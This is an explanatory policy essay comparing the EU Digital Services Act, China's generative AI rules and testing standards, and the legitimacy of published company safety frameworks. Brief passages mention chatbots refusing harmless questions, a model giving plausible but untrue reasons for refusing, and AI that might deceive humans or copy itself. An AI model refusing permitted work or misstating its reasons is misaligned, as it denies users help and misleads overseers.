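Social media companies wrote rules about what people could post long before AI developers wrote usage policies. The European Union now regulates those rules through the Digital Services Act (DSA), which applied to the largest platforms some months before it applied in full in February 2024. Users have since gained explanations of moderation decisions and a way to appeal them, but platforms still decide which lawful content to forbid.

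### What the Act requires of a platform's own rules

Under Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform must explain in clear language what it restricts and how it enforces those restrictions, including any use of algorithms. It must apply and enforce them diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' fundamental rights. The Act does not list lawful content that a platform has to allow, so a platform can ban nudity or advertisements for alcohol if it says so and enforces the ban fairly. Because the clause on rights refers to "applying and enforcing" restrictions, it is unclear whether a court could use that clause to strike down a rule itself.

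Article 17 requires a platform to send the user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post or suspends an account. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or company term the user broke, any use of automation, and the ways to challenge the decision. Users can complain to the platform for free and can then go to a certified out-of-court body. That body's decisions do not bind the platform.

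Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, summarises the further duties of services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks at least once a year. The legislature chose the categories of risk: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections and public security; and harm to health, minors and well-being. Article 35 requires the services to reduce the risks they find, Article 36 lets the Commission demand action in a crisis, and Article 37 makes the services pay for an independent audit every year.

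A platform must examine its terms, among other things, under Article 34 and may have to change them under Article 35. The Commission cannot order a platform to ban a lawful opinion, but it can find that weak rules have left a serious risk in place.

### How two voluntary codes gained legal standing

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a code on illegal hate speech with the European Commission in 2016. They promised to review most valid notices within 24 hours, checking the post against their own rules and, "where necessary", against national law. The Commission found that companies reviewed about 90 per cent of notices within a day in 2020 but only about 64 per cent in 2022, which was still enough to keep the promise.

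In January 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators brought a revised version under the Act. Signatories now aim to review at least two-thirds of notices from designated monitoring organisations within 24 hours. They also promise more data, including on how far recommendation systems spread hateful posts before removal.

The disinformation code dates from 2018, and its signatories expanded it in 2022 to 44 commitments on matters such as political advertising, fact-checking and advertising revenue for false stories. It became a code of conduct under the Act in July 2025. Its text changed little, but by then some companies had reduced their commitments. Twitter, now X, left the code in 2023, and Google declined the fact-checking commitments for Search and YouTube. Much disinformation is lawful, so a company that drops one of these commitments often has no other legal duty to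 do what it had promised.

Before 2025, a company that broke either code risked little more than bad publicity. Now a large platform's yearly audit must cover its commitments under the codes. Keeping those commitments can also help the platform show that it has reduced its risks under Article 35, and refusing to join a code without a proper explanation can count against it. The Commission still cannot fine a company solely for breaching a code. The EU's AI Code of Practice has a similar status, and Google's choice suggests that the AI code's signatories may also become more selective as enforcement gets closer.

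Commitments that a company offers to settle an investigation are much stricter, because once the Commission accepts them, the company can be fined for breaking them. At the end of November 2026, the Commission accepted Meta's commitments on how Facebook and Instagram users report illegal posts and file complaints, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). A platform's own promise thus becomes fully enforceable when it has been negotiated by a regulator that can impose a penalty.

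### What the Transparency Database records

Platforms must send every statement of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million statements that large services submitted over ten days in November 2023. The services cited their own terms as the ground for 99.8 per cent of the decisions and illegality for 0.2 per cent. The Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a similar figure, 99 per cent, for the first half of 2025.

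It is easy to read too much into these percentages because Google Shopping submitted just over half of the 2023 sample. The rule it cited most often, against promotional text laid over a product picture, accounts for roughly a fifth of all the statements and has little to do with free speech.

Platforms also record illegal content as a breach of their terms. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci report in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) that LinkedIn and Pinterest do this whenever a post breaks both the law and their policies. Only Snapchat systematically used the database's field for such overlaps, in 28.9 per cent of cases. The share of decisions based only on private rules must therefore be below 99 per cent, but the database cannot show how far below.

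*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) found that X, by contrast, gave illegal content as the reason in every statement it submitted to the database. In the second half of 2025, X submitted about 220,000 statements, again only on illegal content, while its own transparency report listed nearly 21 million actions under its terms.

Platforms have a practical reason to prefer their own terms, because national laws differ across the EU, while a company can use the same terms in every country. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) also mention this reason in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*. A moderator who relied on the law would have to determine which country's law applied. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million statements from eight platforms, found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically and uniformly across Europe.

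The reasons platforms give are often too general to be useful. Google Shopping used the same standard text to describe the facts in 99.5 per cent of its statements. Facebook cited the same ground, "sections 3.2", for every breach of its terms. A user given that explanation cannot tell which part of a post was the problem, and will struggle to write a good appeal.

The Commission introduced standard templates for platforms' transparency reports in July 2025 and adjusted the database to match. Trujillo and colleagues compared 630 million statements in the database, from eight social media platforms, with the platforms' own reports for the same six months. All eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness. YouTube reported taking almost 30 million actions on user content on its own initiative under its terms, but the database contained about 170,000. X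 submitted nothing on 52 days. The researchers could not establish which record was more accurate, or whether companies had made errors or interpreted the instructions differently.

The form may be partly at fault. Platforms have to assign each decision to one of seventeen categories, and Ranucci and colleagues point out that these overlap. The catch-all category for other breaches of a company's terms has subcategories for nudity and age limits, although protecting minors has its own category. Any ban on harmful content is also a company term, so a platform often has two accurate labels and no rule for choosing between them. They also used an AI model to sort the terms of 31 services into the categories, but it agreed poorly with their human annotator, so the overlap in the published form is better evidence than the model's results. They suggest a compulsory field for the kind of rule involved,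 to separate bans on harmful content from commercial and procedural rules.

The public has learned less from hundreds of millions of entries than it might have from a much smaller number of specific ones. Regulators who design forms for AI incidents or transparency reports could run into the same problem.

### Appeals and fines

The figures on appeals are more encouraging. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a personal website that adds up the companies' own reports, has the most recent figures on complaints to platforms. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of disputes handled outside the platforms. The Centre is a certified body that covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and three other services.

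| Route | Period | Cases | Platform's decision reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the platform (European Commission) | First two years of the Act | 165 million | 30 per cent |
| Complaint to the platform (Maynard) | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39 per cent, at least in part |
| Out-of-court bodies (European Commission) | January to June 2025 | More than 1,800 | 52 per cent of closed cases |
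| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | About 2,900 | 59 per cent |

These figures show that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years when they applied their own rules a second time. None of them is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a case.

The out-of-court system works less well than the 59 per cent figure suggests. Appeals Centre Europe made more than 10,200 decisions, but in 72 per cent of them the platform had not supplied the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. Most of those cases concerned suspended accounts. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but could examine the content in fewer than 150. A default ruling does not oblige the platform to restore anything, and the Centre often does not learn whether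 the platform has done so.

When the Centre does review a case, it checks whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions that refer to human rights. In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude. The Centre found that the blurring in the picture met Meta's rules on nudity, and Meta restored the picture. The Centre did not have to decide whether an adult in Czechia should need to blur such a picture.

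The Commission can fine the largest services up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover, and has imposed at least three fines:

- X had to pay €120 million in December 2025, in what Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, describes as the first decision of its kind. The Commission objected to X's paid "blue checkmark", its advertising register and its treatment of researchers who wanted data.
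- Temu, an online marketplace, had to pay €200 million in May 2026. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*, a law firm's summary, attributes this to a poor assessment of the risk from illegal products.
- AliExpress, another marketplace, had to pay €550 million in July 2026, according to the European Commission's list of enforcement actions. The Commission had provisionally found a year earlier that it did too little about illegal goods.

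The Temu case matters for AI because the company had carried out a risk assessment and the Commission judged it inadequate. On 3 December 2026 the Commission made a similar provisional finding against Meta over fraudulent advertisements. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Meta for not properly examining known tactics, such as fake endorsements by public figures, and for learning too little over four yearly assessments. SB 53 gives California no comparable power. The European process is slow, however. The Commission opened the Meta case in April 2024, more than two and a half years before the provisional finding, and a similar delay would span several generations of AI models.

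### Does legal recognition strengthen private speech rules?

One objection to the Act is that it gives company rules a new public authority. Breach of a platform's terms is now one of two official grounds for removing content, regulators collect statistics on breaches, and certified bodies interpret the terms. Kaushal and colleagues find it paradoxical that the Act is meant to make what is illegal offline illegal online too, yet platforms say they hardly ever moderate on the basis of law.

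A related fear is that governments could use company terms to suppress speech they have no power to ban. An official who cannot outlaw false claims about vaccines could press a platform to treat them as a systemic risk. The platform might then remove the claims under its terms, without a vote in any parliament.

The reply is that platforms already had this power under their contracts with users, and that the Act subjects it to review. Before the Act, a platform could delete a lawful post without telling the author why, unless national law said otherwise. Now it must give a reason and take the author's rights into account. Courts have started to apply these duties. In July 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled that X had broken the Act by limiting the visibility of a user's account without adequately explaining the restriction to him. However, Peers notes that the case law has not yet clarified whether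 individuals can themselves enforce the Act against platforms.

The reply seems legally correct, and the 99 per cent figure does not refute it, because there is no comparable figure from before the Act. In practice, though, the review has been limited. None of the three fines appears to have depended on whether a rule about lawful speech respected users' rights, and out-of-court bodies mostly check whether platforms followed their own policies. Users are more likely than before to have a platform's rules applied correctly, but they have hardly any say in what those rules are.

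The fear of indirect censorship is harder to assess. Article 35 also requires platforms to consider how their safeguards affect fundamental rights, so a company could not simply delete everything risky. But pressure from regulators may not show up in a database that records the reason for a decision as a breach of terms.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Another chatbot, Grok, was already part of an investigation of X (The Irish Times,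 2026, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*).

Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that the decision covers only the parts that retrieve information, not conversation. It adds that classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have given OpenAI legal protection meant for companies that host other people's content. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, find no clear division between the two in the decision. The Act also covers systems related to a designated service, and they think the chat function could be one. Even if it is not, they expect an assessment of the search function to examine how the underlying model selects and ranks information.

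The wider reading would require OpenAI to assess some of the harms that the AI Code of Practice left for companies to consider. Under the Act, OpenAI must assess risks whether or not they are specific to advanced models, and these include risks to fundamental rights, minors and mental well-being. Outside researchers will also be able to request data from OpenAI to study those risks.

As a search engine, however, ChatGPT does not have all the duties of a social network. The Act's wording applies Article 17 to hosting services, and the rules on complaints and out-of-court disputes to online platforms. Under the designation, OpenAI must therefore carry out risk assessments and undergo audits, but ChatGPT users do not clearly have a right to an explanation.

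### Why a refusal is not a removal

Even if those articles did apply, they would fit a chatbot badly. The Act defines content moderation as action against illegal or forbidden material that users provide. When a model declines to answer a question about drug doses, the company has not removed a user's post, so there may be nothing to restore.

A model's refusal also may not come from applying a written rule. A moderator can cite the clause that a post broke, but a model's behavior comes largely from training, and any reason it gives for refusing may be a plausible explanation rather than the actual cause. Many restrictions will also be hard to notice, because a user who gets a vague answer, or one that leaves out a relevant fact, may think it complete, whereas a user who has lost a post knows what is missing.

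The remedies also differ. A platform can restore one photograph without affecting anything else, but correcting a model's tendency to avoid a subject may require new instructions or further training, which could change its answers to millions of other people. Users can often get round a refusal by rewording the request, so an individual appeal would seldom be worthwhile if it took 65 days, the average at Appeals Centre Europe.

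The comparison holds much better for account suspensions. A customer suspended for allegedly breaking a developer's usage policy loses access to a service under a written rule, much as a suspended Instagram user does. A duty to give reasons and hear an appeal would therefore need few changes. For refusals, auditors could instead ask successive versions of a model the same lawful questions and publish how often, and on which subjects, each version declined to answer.

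## How does China's approach to AI values differ?

China already requires developers to measure how often their models refuse harmless questions. Under the same system, the government decides what content a model must avoid and what score it must reach. California and the EU mostly prescribe steps for developers to follow and let them decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The 2023 measures and the register of services

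China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies. They took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's translation, they exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. The *Interim Measures* would therefore probably not cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing, though other Chinese laws could apply.

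Under Article 4, anyone who provides or uses such a service must uphold the "core socialist values", twelve ideals that the Communist Party has promoted since 2012, including patriotism, equality and the rule of law. The article also prohibits incitement to subvert the state, and requires providers to avoid discrimination and respect other people's rights. The April 2023 draft had required AI-generated content to "embody" the values, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China seeks to regulate AI technology demands content reflect core socialist values* (2023). The final wording is easier to satisfy for content such as computer code or recipes.

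Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. A developer files its model with the national CAC, while a business that only calls a filed model through a software interface registers with a local office. Both must display the model's name and its filing or registration number to users.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing and 955 applications had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Cui (2025) reported in China Daily that the national register held only 64 services at the end of 2023. In Beijing, filing takes two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

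The CAC can take down a service that skips the procedure. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) also describes the criminal prosecution of the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, over pornography the service generated. In July 2026, the CAC announced that it had dealt with more than 14,000 offending products in a campaign against the misuse of AI, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's newsletter, *人工智能月刊* (2026). This is over six times the number of services and applications on the registers, which suggests many products reach the public without going through either route.

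### How does a regulator test for values?

Article 4 gives developers no way to measure whether a model upholds a value. TC260, the state committee for cybersecurity standards, supplied one in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025 with most of the same figures. The national standard is formally voluntary, but its stated purposes include supporting the filing process, so a company that wants to file has good reason to comply.

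Both texts list 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Minimum test questions for each | Minimum keywords for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 | None |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | None |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 | None |

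The first group turns the twelve ideals into eight kinds of forbidden content, including inciting separatism, promoting terrorism, spreading pornography and harming the national image. A model passes by avoiding this content, so the pass rate does not measure whether the model promotes ideals such as harmony or friendship.

The developer builds the test materials itself. It needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week, and a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out the 31 risks, which it updates every month. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Those it should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as gender and health.

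These minimums also reflect value judgments. A developer must write at least 50 questions about the single risk of endangering national security and interests or harming the national image, but only 20 about endangering someone's physical or mental health. The developer must also write at least 450 questions about discrimination, across nine categories. The EU, by contrast, removed discrimination from the risks that every signatory to its Code must assess.

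The standard also covers training data. A developer must reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must be free of the listed risks. Software checks a tenth of the data, and at least 98 per cent of that must pass.

### A model that fails by refusing too much

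Suppose a company tests a new chatbot and gets these results:

| Test | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, as judged by people | At least 900 of 1,000 | 930 | Pass |
| Safe answers, as judged by software | At least 900 of 1,000 | 915 | Pass |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | At least 285 of 300 | 288 | Pass |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | At most 15 of 300 | 18 | Fail |

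The chatbot fails this part of the 2025 standard because it has to pass every test. Making it more cautious would probably make the problem worse. The company has to train it to answer more of the harmless questions without giving unsafe answers to the others.

The combined pass mark can also hide a serious weakness. If the company writes only the minimum 20 questions about trade secrets in a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A chatbot that revealed a secret in response to each one would lose only about one percentage point and could still pass.

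Under the 2024 document, the company can run the tests itself or hire someone else. If it runs them itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance must sign the report, which it submits with its filing. The company can report a failed item with an explanation and a plan to fix it, and the document does not require the filing to be refused automatically.

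Companies that test their own chatbots may be able to repeat a test with new samples until they pass. Suppose a chatbot refuses 30 of the 500 questions it should answer, or 6 per cent. Each time the company drew a random sample of 300 of those questions, the unchanged chatbot would have about a one-in-six chance of passing. A regulator that saw only the final report might not know how many samples the company had drawn.

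### Content in China, procedure in California and the EU

| Question | China | California and the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the values? | Government ministries and state standards bodies | Developers, within risk categories that the law or an official code sets |
| What do the rules fix? | Forbidden content and pass marks | Mainly procedure |
| What can the public see? | The rules, the pass marks and the list of approved services | In California, each developer's framework and a summary of its results; in the EU, summaries where necessary |
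| Who can change the values? | The same ministries and standards bodies | The developer can change its thresholds, and lawmakers or the Code's drafters can change the categories |

People in China can look up the score a chatbot needs to pass, but not its actual score, because the 2024 document requires the company to submit its report but doesn't require publication. A group like the Midas Project would therefore struggle to check a Chinese company against the state's passing scores. In California, SB 53 sets no passing score, but the public can often read about a model's results, so such a group could check a developer against its own promises.

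The state can also add requirements quickly. The CAC issued measures on chatbots that imitate human personalities on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Providers must assess how dependent users are on the service, warn them about excessive use and intervene when they show signs of addiction or extreme emotion. The measures also add limits on content.

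Chinese rules also regulate usage policies in more detail than SB 53 does. The 2024 document required a company to act against users who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day, for example by suspending their service. The 2025 standard lets the company set the number but requires it to announce the rule to users. SB 53 only requires a developer to disclose its general restrictions on use.

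### Company influence in China and content rules in the West

Chinese companies helped write the rules they must follow. The 2025 standard lists 41 drafting organisations, 23 of them companies, including Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei's cloud business and MiniMax. The rest are universities and state bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The list does not show who proposed which provision, but the companies could at least explain what was technically feasible. They may also have wanted the limit on refusals, because a chatbot that refuses too often is hard to sell.

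Companies also interpret the rules in their daily work. "Harming the national image" could cover a false story about a massacre or an accurate report of a food scandal. Each company has to decide which answers fall into the category, write the questions and choose the keywords. Because the government can punish companies for being too lenient, they have a reason to interpret the category broadly. The limit on refusals only partly offsets this.

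Western governments also set some content rules directly. American federal law bans child sexual abuse material, including computer-generated images that look like real children. Germany punishes Holocaust denial. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order covers only government purchases, but it shows that an elected government may also want to influence a model's political answers.

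The child abuse and Holocaust laws each ban a fairly narrow kind of material, and a court decides afterwards whether someone broke the law. By contrast, a Chinese developer has to show before release that its model avoids all 31 risks, including some as vague as "other content prohibited by laws". An American company can release a chatbot that criticises the government without first asking the government to assess the chatbot's answers.

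### Could China adopt frontier safety frameworks?

None of the 31 risks specifically covers biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control of a model. The 2024 document included an instruction to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help to create biological weapons, but it set no test or pass mark. The requirements of the 2025 standard omit that instruction. A developer could therefore meet every pass mark without testing for the main dangers that SB 53 addresses.

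Even so, official concern about those dangers has grown. Zhang and colleagues note that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, TC260 updated a non-binding framework that covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. TC260 also issued guidance on responding to AI emergencies, which it divides into four levels of severity.

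Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, pledging to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Five more signed an updated version in July 2025, which also covers the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". That month the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework much like the Western ones. Under this framework, a model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger protection, and the release or further development of one that crosses a "red line" may be restricted.

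There is little public evidence that Chinese companies have followed this model. Three of them, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but Zhang and colleagues found that none had done so. They also cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities without releasing the results.

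In November 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed making safety frameworks part of China's emergency-response system, and presented a later version at a conference in June 2026. The Emergency Response Law divides disaster management into four phases, and AI developers would have tasks in each under the proposal.

| Phase | What developers would do |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and decide in advance which safeguards each one triggers |
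| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly and watch for suspicious use |
| Response and rescue | Restrict or suspend a dangerous model and report the incident |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate what went wrong and revise the safeguards |

Frameworks would mainly serve the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require both the frameworks and evaluations of catastrophic risk. They argue that regulators can build on China's existing system of pre-release assessment, and that the country's security standard shows regulators are willing to set numerical thresholds. They add that voluntary promises may not last, citing Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

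The proposal seems practical, but Chinese regulators would have less company practice to build on than California had in 2025. They could start from the Shanghai framework or write the thresholds themselves. Writing their own would fit their existing approach better and would give China a public limit on dangerous capabilities that applies equally to every developer, which neither SB 53 nor the EU Code has.

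The legislature has not adopted the idea. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于修改《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》等十五部法律的决定* (2026) amended the Emergency Response Law on 6 November, but changed only which levels of government one article covers. The idea may have another chance in a national statute devoted to AI, which China still lacks. An official of the state planning agency promised on 3 November to speed up work on one and on safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

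### Should the state or the company choose?

Because the state writes the rules, it is clear who is responsible for them. Anyone who objects to a Chinese chatbot's limits can find the rule and the bodies that issued it. The same minimum applies to every company, so a developer cannot lower its requirements because a rival has released a riskier model. OpenAI's framework allows OpenAI to do this under certain conditions. Small companies also do not have to decide for themselves what content is acceptable.

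But Chinese citizens cannot vote out the people who wrote the rules or campaign freely against them. The rules also restrict what people can learn about their government from a chatbot. A model must answer most ordinary questions about China's political system while avoiding anything that harms the national image, so developers are safest training it to give officially acceptable answers. Users may not notice what those answers leave out. The government also has its own interests as a regulator, investor, supplier and customer of AI companies, and Zhang and colleagues cite legal research on the tension between these roles.

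AI rules can vary more when companies write them than when the government does. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for two purposes, while OpenAI agreed to all lawful uses. A customer who dislikes one company's political or moral choices can try another company's model, and a bad rule at one company need not affect the whole market. Having companies write the rules also keeps the government from deciding what most chatbots say about it, which seems a decisive advantage for political speech.

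The advantage is smaller for catastrophic risk, because the least careful company can harm people who chose a more careful one. Voters did not choose the executives who decide how much of that danger is acceptable.

China's system both sets a minimum standard for AI models and controls their political content. The lack of free public debate is a strong objection to how China does both, but an elected legislature could do the first without the second. For example, it could set a pass mark for refusing to help with biological weapons without regulating what models say about the country's leaders.

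## Does publication make company-written rules legitimate?

California lets AI developers write their own safety rules but requires them to publish those rules. Whether publication gives a developer any right to set the rules depends on what legitimacy requires.

Legitimacy here means the right to make rules for other people. Buchanan and Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* distinguishes having this right from being widely believed to have it. Having the right is also different from making good rules. If a retired judge began deciding cases on her own authority, her rulings might be excellent, but nobody would have to obey them.

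A usage policy makes rules for other people. A safety framework is a harder case, because it binds only the company that wrote it. But a developer that decides when a model is safe enough to release also decides how much danger other people have to live with, as a factory would if it set its own emissions limits. The developer therefore needs some justification for making that decision for everyone else.

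### What do theories of publicity require?

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that a political principle is unjust if people can act on it only by hiding it. One of his examples is a large state that plans to absorb any small neighbour whose land divides its own. If it announced the plan, the small states would unite against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) stresses that a principle can pass Kant's test and still be wrong. It also draws the awkward conclusion from his examples that the more powerful rulers are, the more they can openly admit, because nobody can resist them.

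OpenAI's clause allowing it to lower its requirements after a rival's release easily passes Kant's publicity test, since OpenAI published the clause and can still use it. The clause may pass because it is fair, or only because nobody who objected could do anything about it.

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that people must also be able to tell what a public rule demands, get the information needed to apply it, and check whether others broadly comply. A promise that risks will be "sufficiently minimized" fails the first requirement. Rawls also thought that people should justify political power with reasons that all reasonable citizens could be expected to accept. A developer's wish to keep up with its competitors may persuade its shareholders, but it is a poor reason to give other people who bear the risk.

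G. A. Cohen, a critic of Rawls, replied that a sound principle may be impossible to verify. For instance, couples should share housework fairly, even though no outsider could measure whether they do. A good-faith effort is enough. A developer could similarly argue that careful judgment about a new technology can't be reduced to rules that outsiders can check. The argument is weaker for a company than for a couple, because a company can lose a lot of money by delaying a product, and strangers have little reason to assume it is acting in good faith.

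The legal philosopher Lon Fuller made stability part of the same ideal. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he described an imaginary king who fails to make law in eight ways, including keeping his rules secret, changing them so often that nobody can follow them, and publishing them and then ignoring them. SB 53 addresses the last of these by requiring a developer to follow its own framework. It does less about frequent changes, since a developer can revise its framework whenever it likes. Fuller's requirements are mostly about form, so a clear, stable and published rule could still expose people to far too much danger.

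Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies that have no electorate, such as the World Trade Organization. They consider the consent of governments too weak a test of legitimacy, and full democracy an unrealistic one. On their account, a legitimate institution has the continuing consent of democratic states, respects basic human rights, keeps to its own stated goals and procedures, and provides benefits at least as great as any feasible alternative would. Outsiders must also have enough reliable information to judge whether it meets these conditions and to dispute the standards it applies to itself.

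Company frameworks meet some of these conditions. California's elected legislature agreed to the arrangement, and a company that ignores its own procedures can be fined. But a public agency might set better limits, and a developer doesn't have to answer anyone who argues that its thresholds are too high.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) examines power exercised through computer systems. He asks what people use this power for, how they use it, and who gave them the right to it. A good answer to one question doesn't settle the others. In his view, the right to govern has to come from democratic authorisation, and those who govern must also stay within set limits, apply clear rules consistently, and let people challenge their decisions.

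Lazar thinks publicity is part of legitimacy itself, because people cannot authorise or challenge what they cannot see. He imagines a town that secretly chooses 100 residents to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record of the choice. The next day, none of them can show that they have any authority, and he concludes that the town's attempt to authorise them has failed. He thinks a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether power is being used properly, though he does not expect every citizen to understand every detail.

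Under this argument, publication is necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient. For example, a stranger who published a detailed plan to fine people for littering would still need the town's permission to carry it out.

Developers could answer that they have permission, because Californians elected the legislators who passed SB 53, and those legislators chose to let companies set their own thresholds. This is the best argument for the legitimacy of company frameworks, and governments delegate many other decisions similarly. However, Lazar compares authorisation to consent, which counts for less when people don't know what they are agreeing to. The legislature approved a process for writing frameworks, including future versions. It is hard to read that as approval of any particular level of risk, and people outside California did not elect that legislature.

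### What publication gives people and what it leaves out

| What an outsider might want | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| To read a framework | Yes, apart from redactions | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| To compare companies | Yes, on the ten topics that large developers must cover | The AI Office can do this with the full texts |
| To check what a company did | Partly, from its transparency reports | The AI Office can do this with detailed Model Reports |
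| To have a breach punished | Only if the Attorney General sues | Only if the Commission finds a breach of the AI Act |
| To vote on a framework | No | No |
| To appeal against a model's release | No | No |

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant 2004) defines accountability as some people having the right to hold others to a standard, judge whether they have met it, and penalise them if they have not. Openness alone does not meet this definition. SB 53 gives a group like the Midas Project the means to judge a developer against a standard the developer set, but only the state can penalise the developer.

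The EU gives its regulator, the AI Office, much more of what it needs to hold developers accountable, but the public mostly has to trust the Office to do its job well. The European approach may therefore be better at making models safe, while California's comes closer to what Lazar means by publicity, because citizens can examine the rules themselves.

Publication is also less useful to people who cannot act on what they read. A customer who dislikes a usage policy can often switch to another company's model, but someone who objects to a safety framework's threshold for biological weapons cannot avoid the danger by switching.

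### Do published frameworks inform anyone?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examines what outsiders can learn from these documents. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, compiled 65 weighted criteria from practice in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then applied them to the frameworks of twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, giving more credit for firm commitments than for phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

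| Area, each a quarter of the total | Median | Best company | Score from combining every best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

OpenAI scored 33 per cent overall, just behind Anthropic, and Cohere came last with 8 per cent. The last column takes the highest score any company achieved on each criterion, so it shows what a company could score by copying its peers. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow established methods from banks and nuclear operators. In risk analysis, the best practices combined score only 39 per cent, perhaps because nobody has yet developed good methods.

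Readers can learn some things from the frameworks. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But nine scored zero for having a process to find dangers not already on their lists, and the median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent. All twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

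These scores measure documents rather than safety, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A company also earns credit for having a threshold, even one that is far too high. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third, and some of the same researchers helped develop the benchmark. They did publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. The study mostly covers texts from before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show whether the law has improved companies' frameworks.

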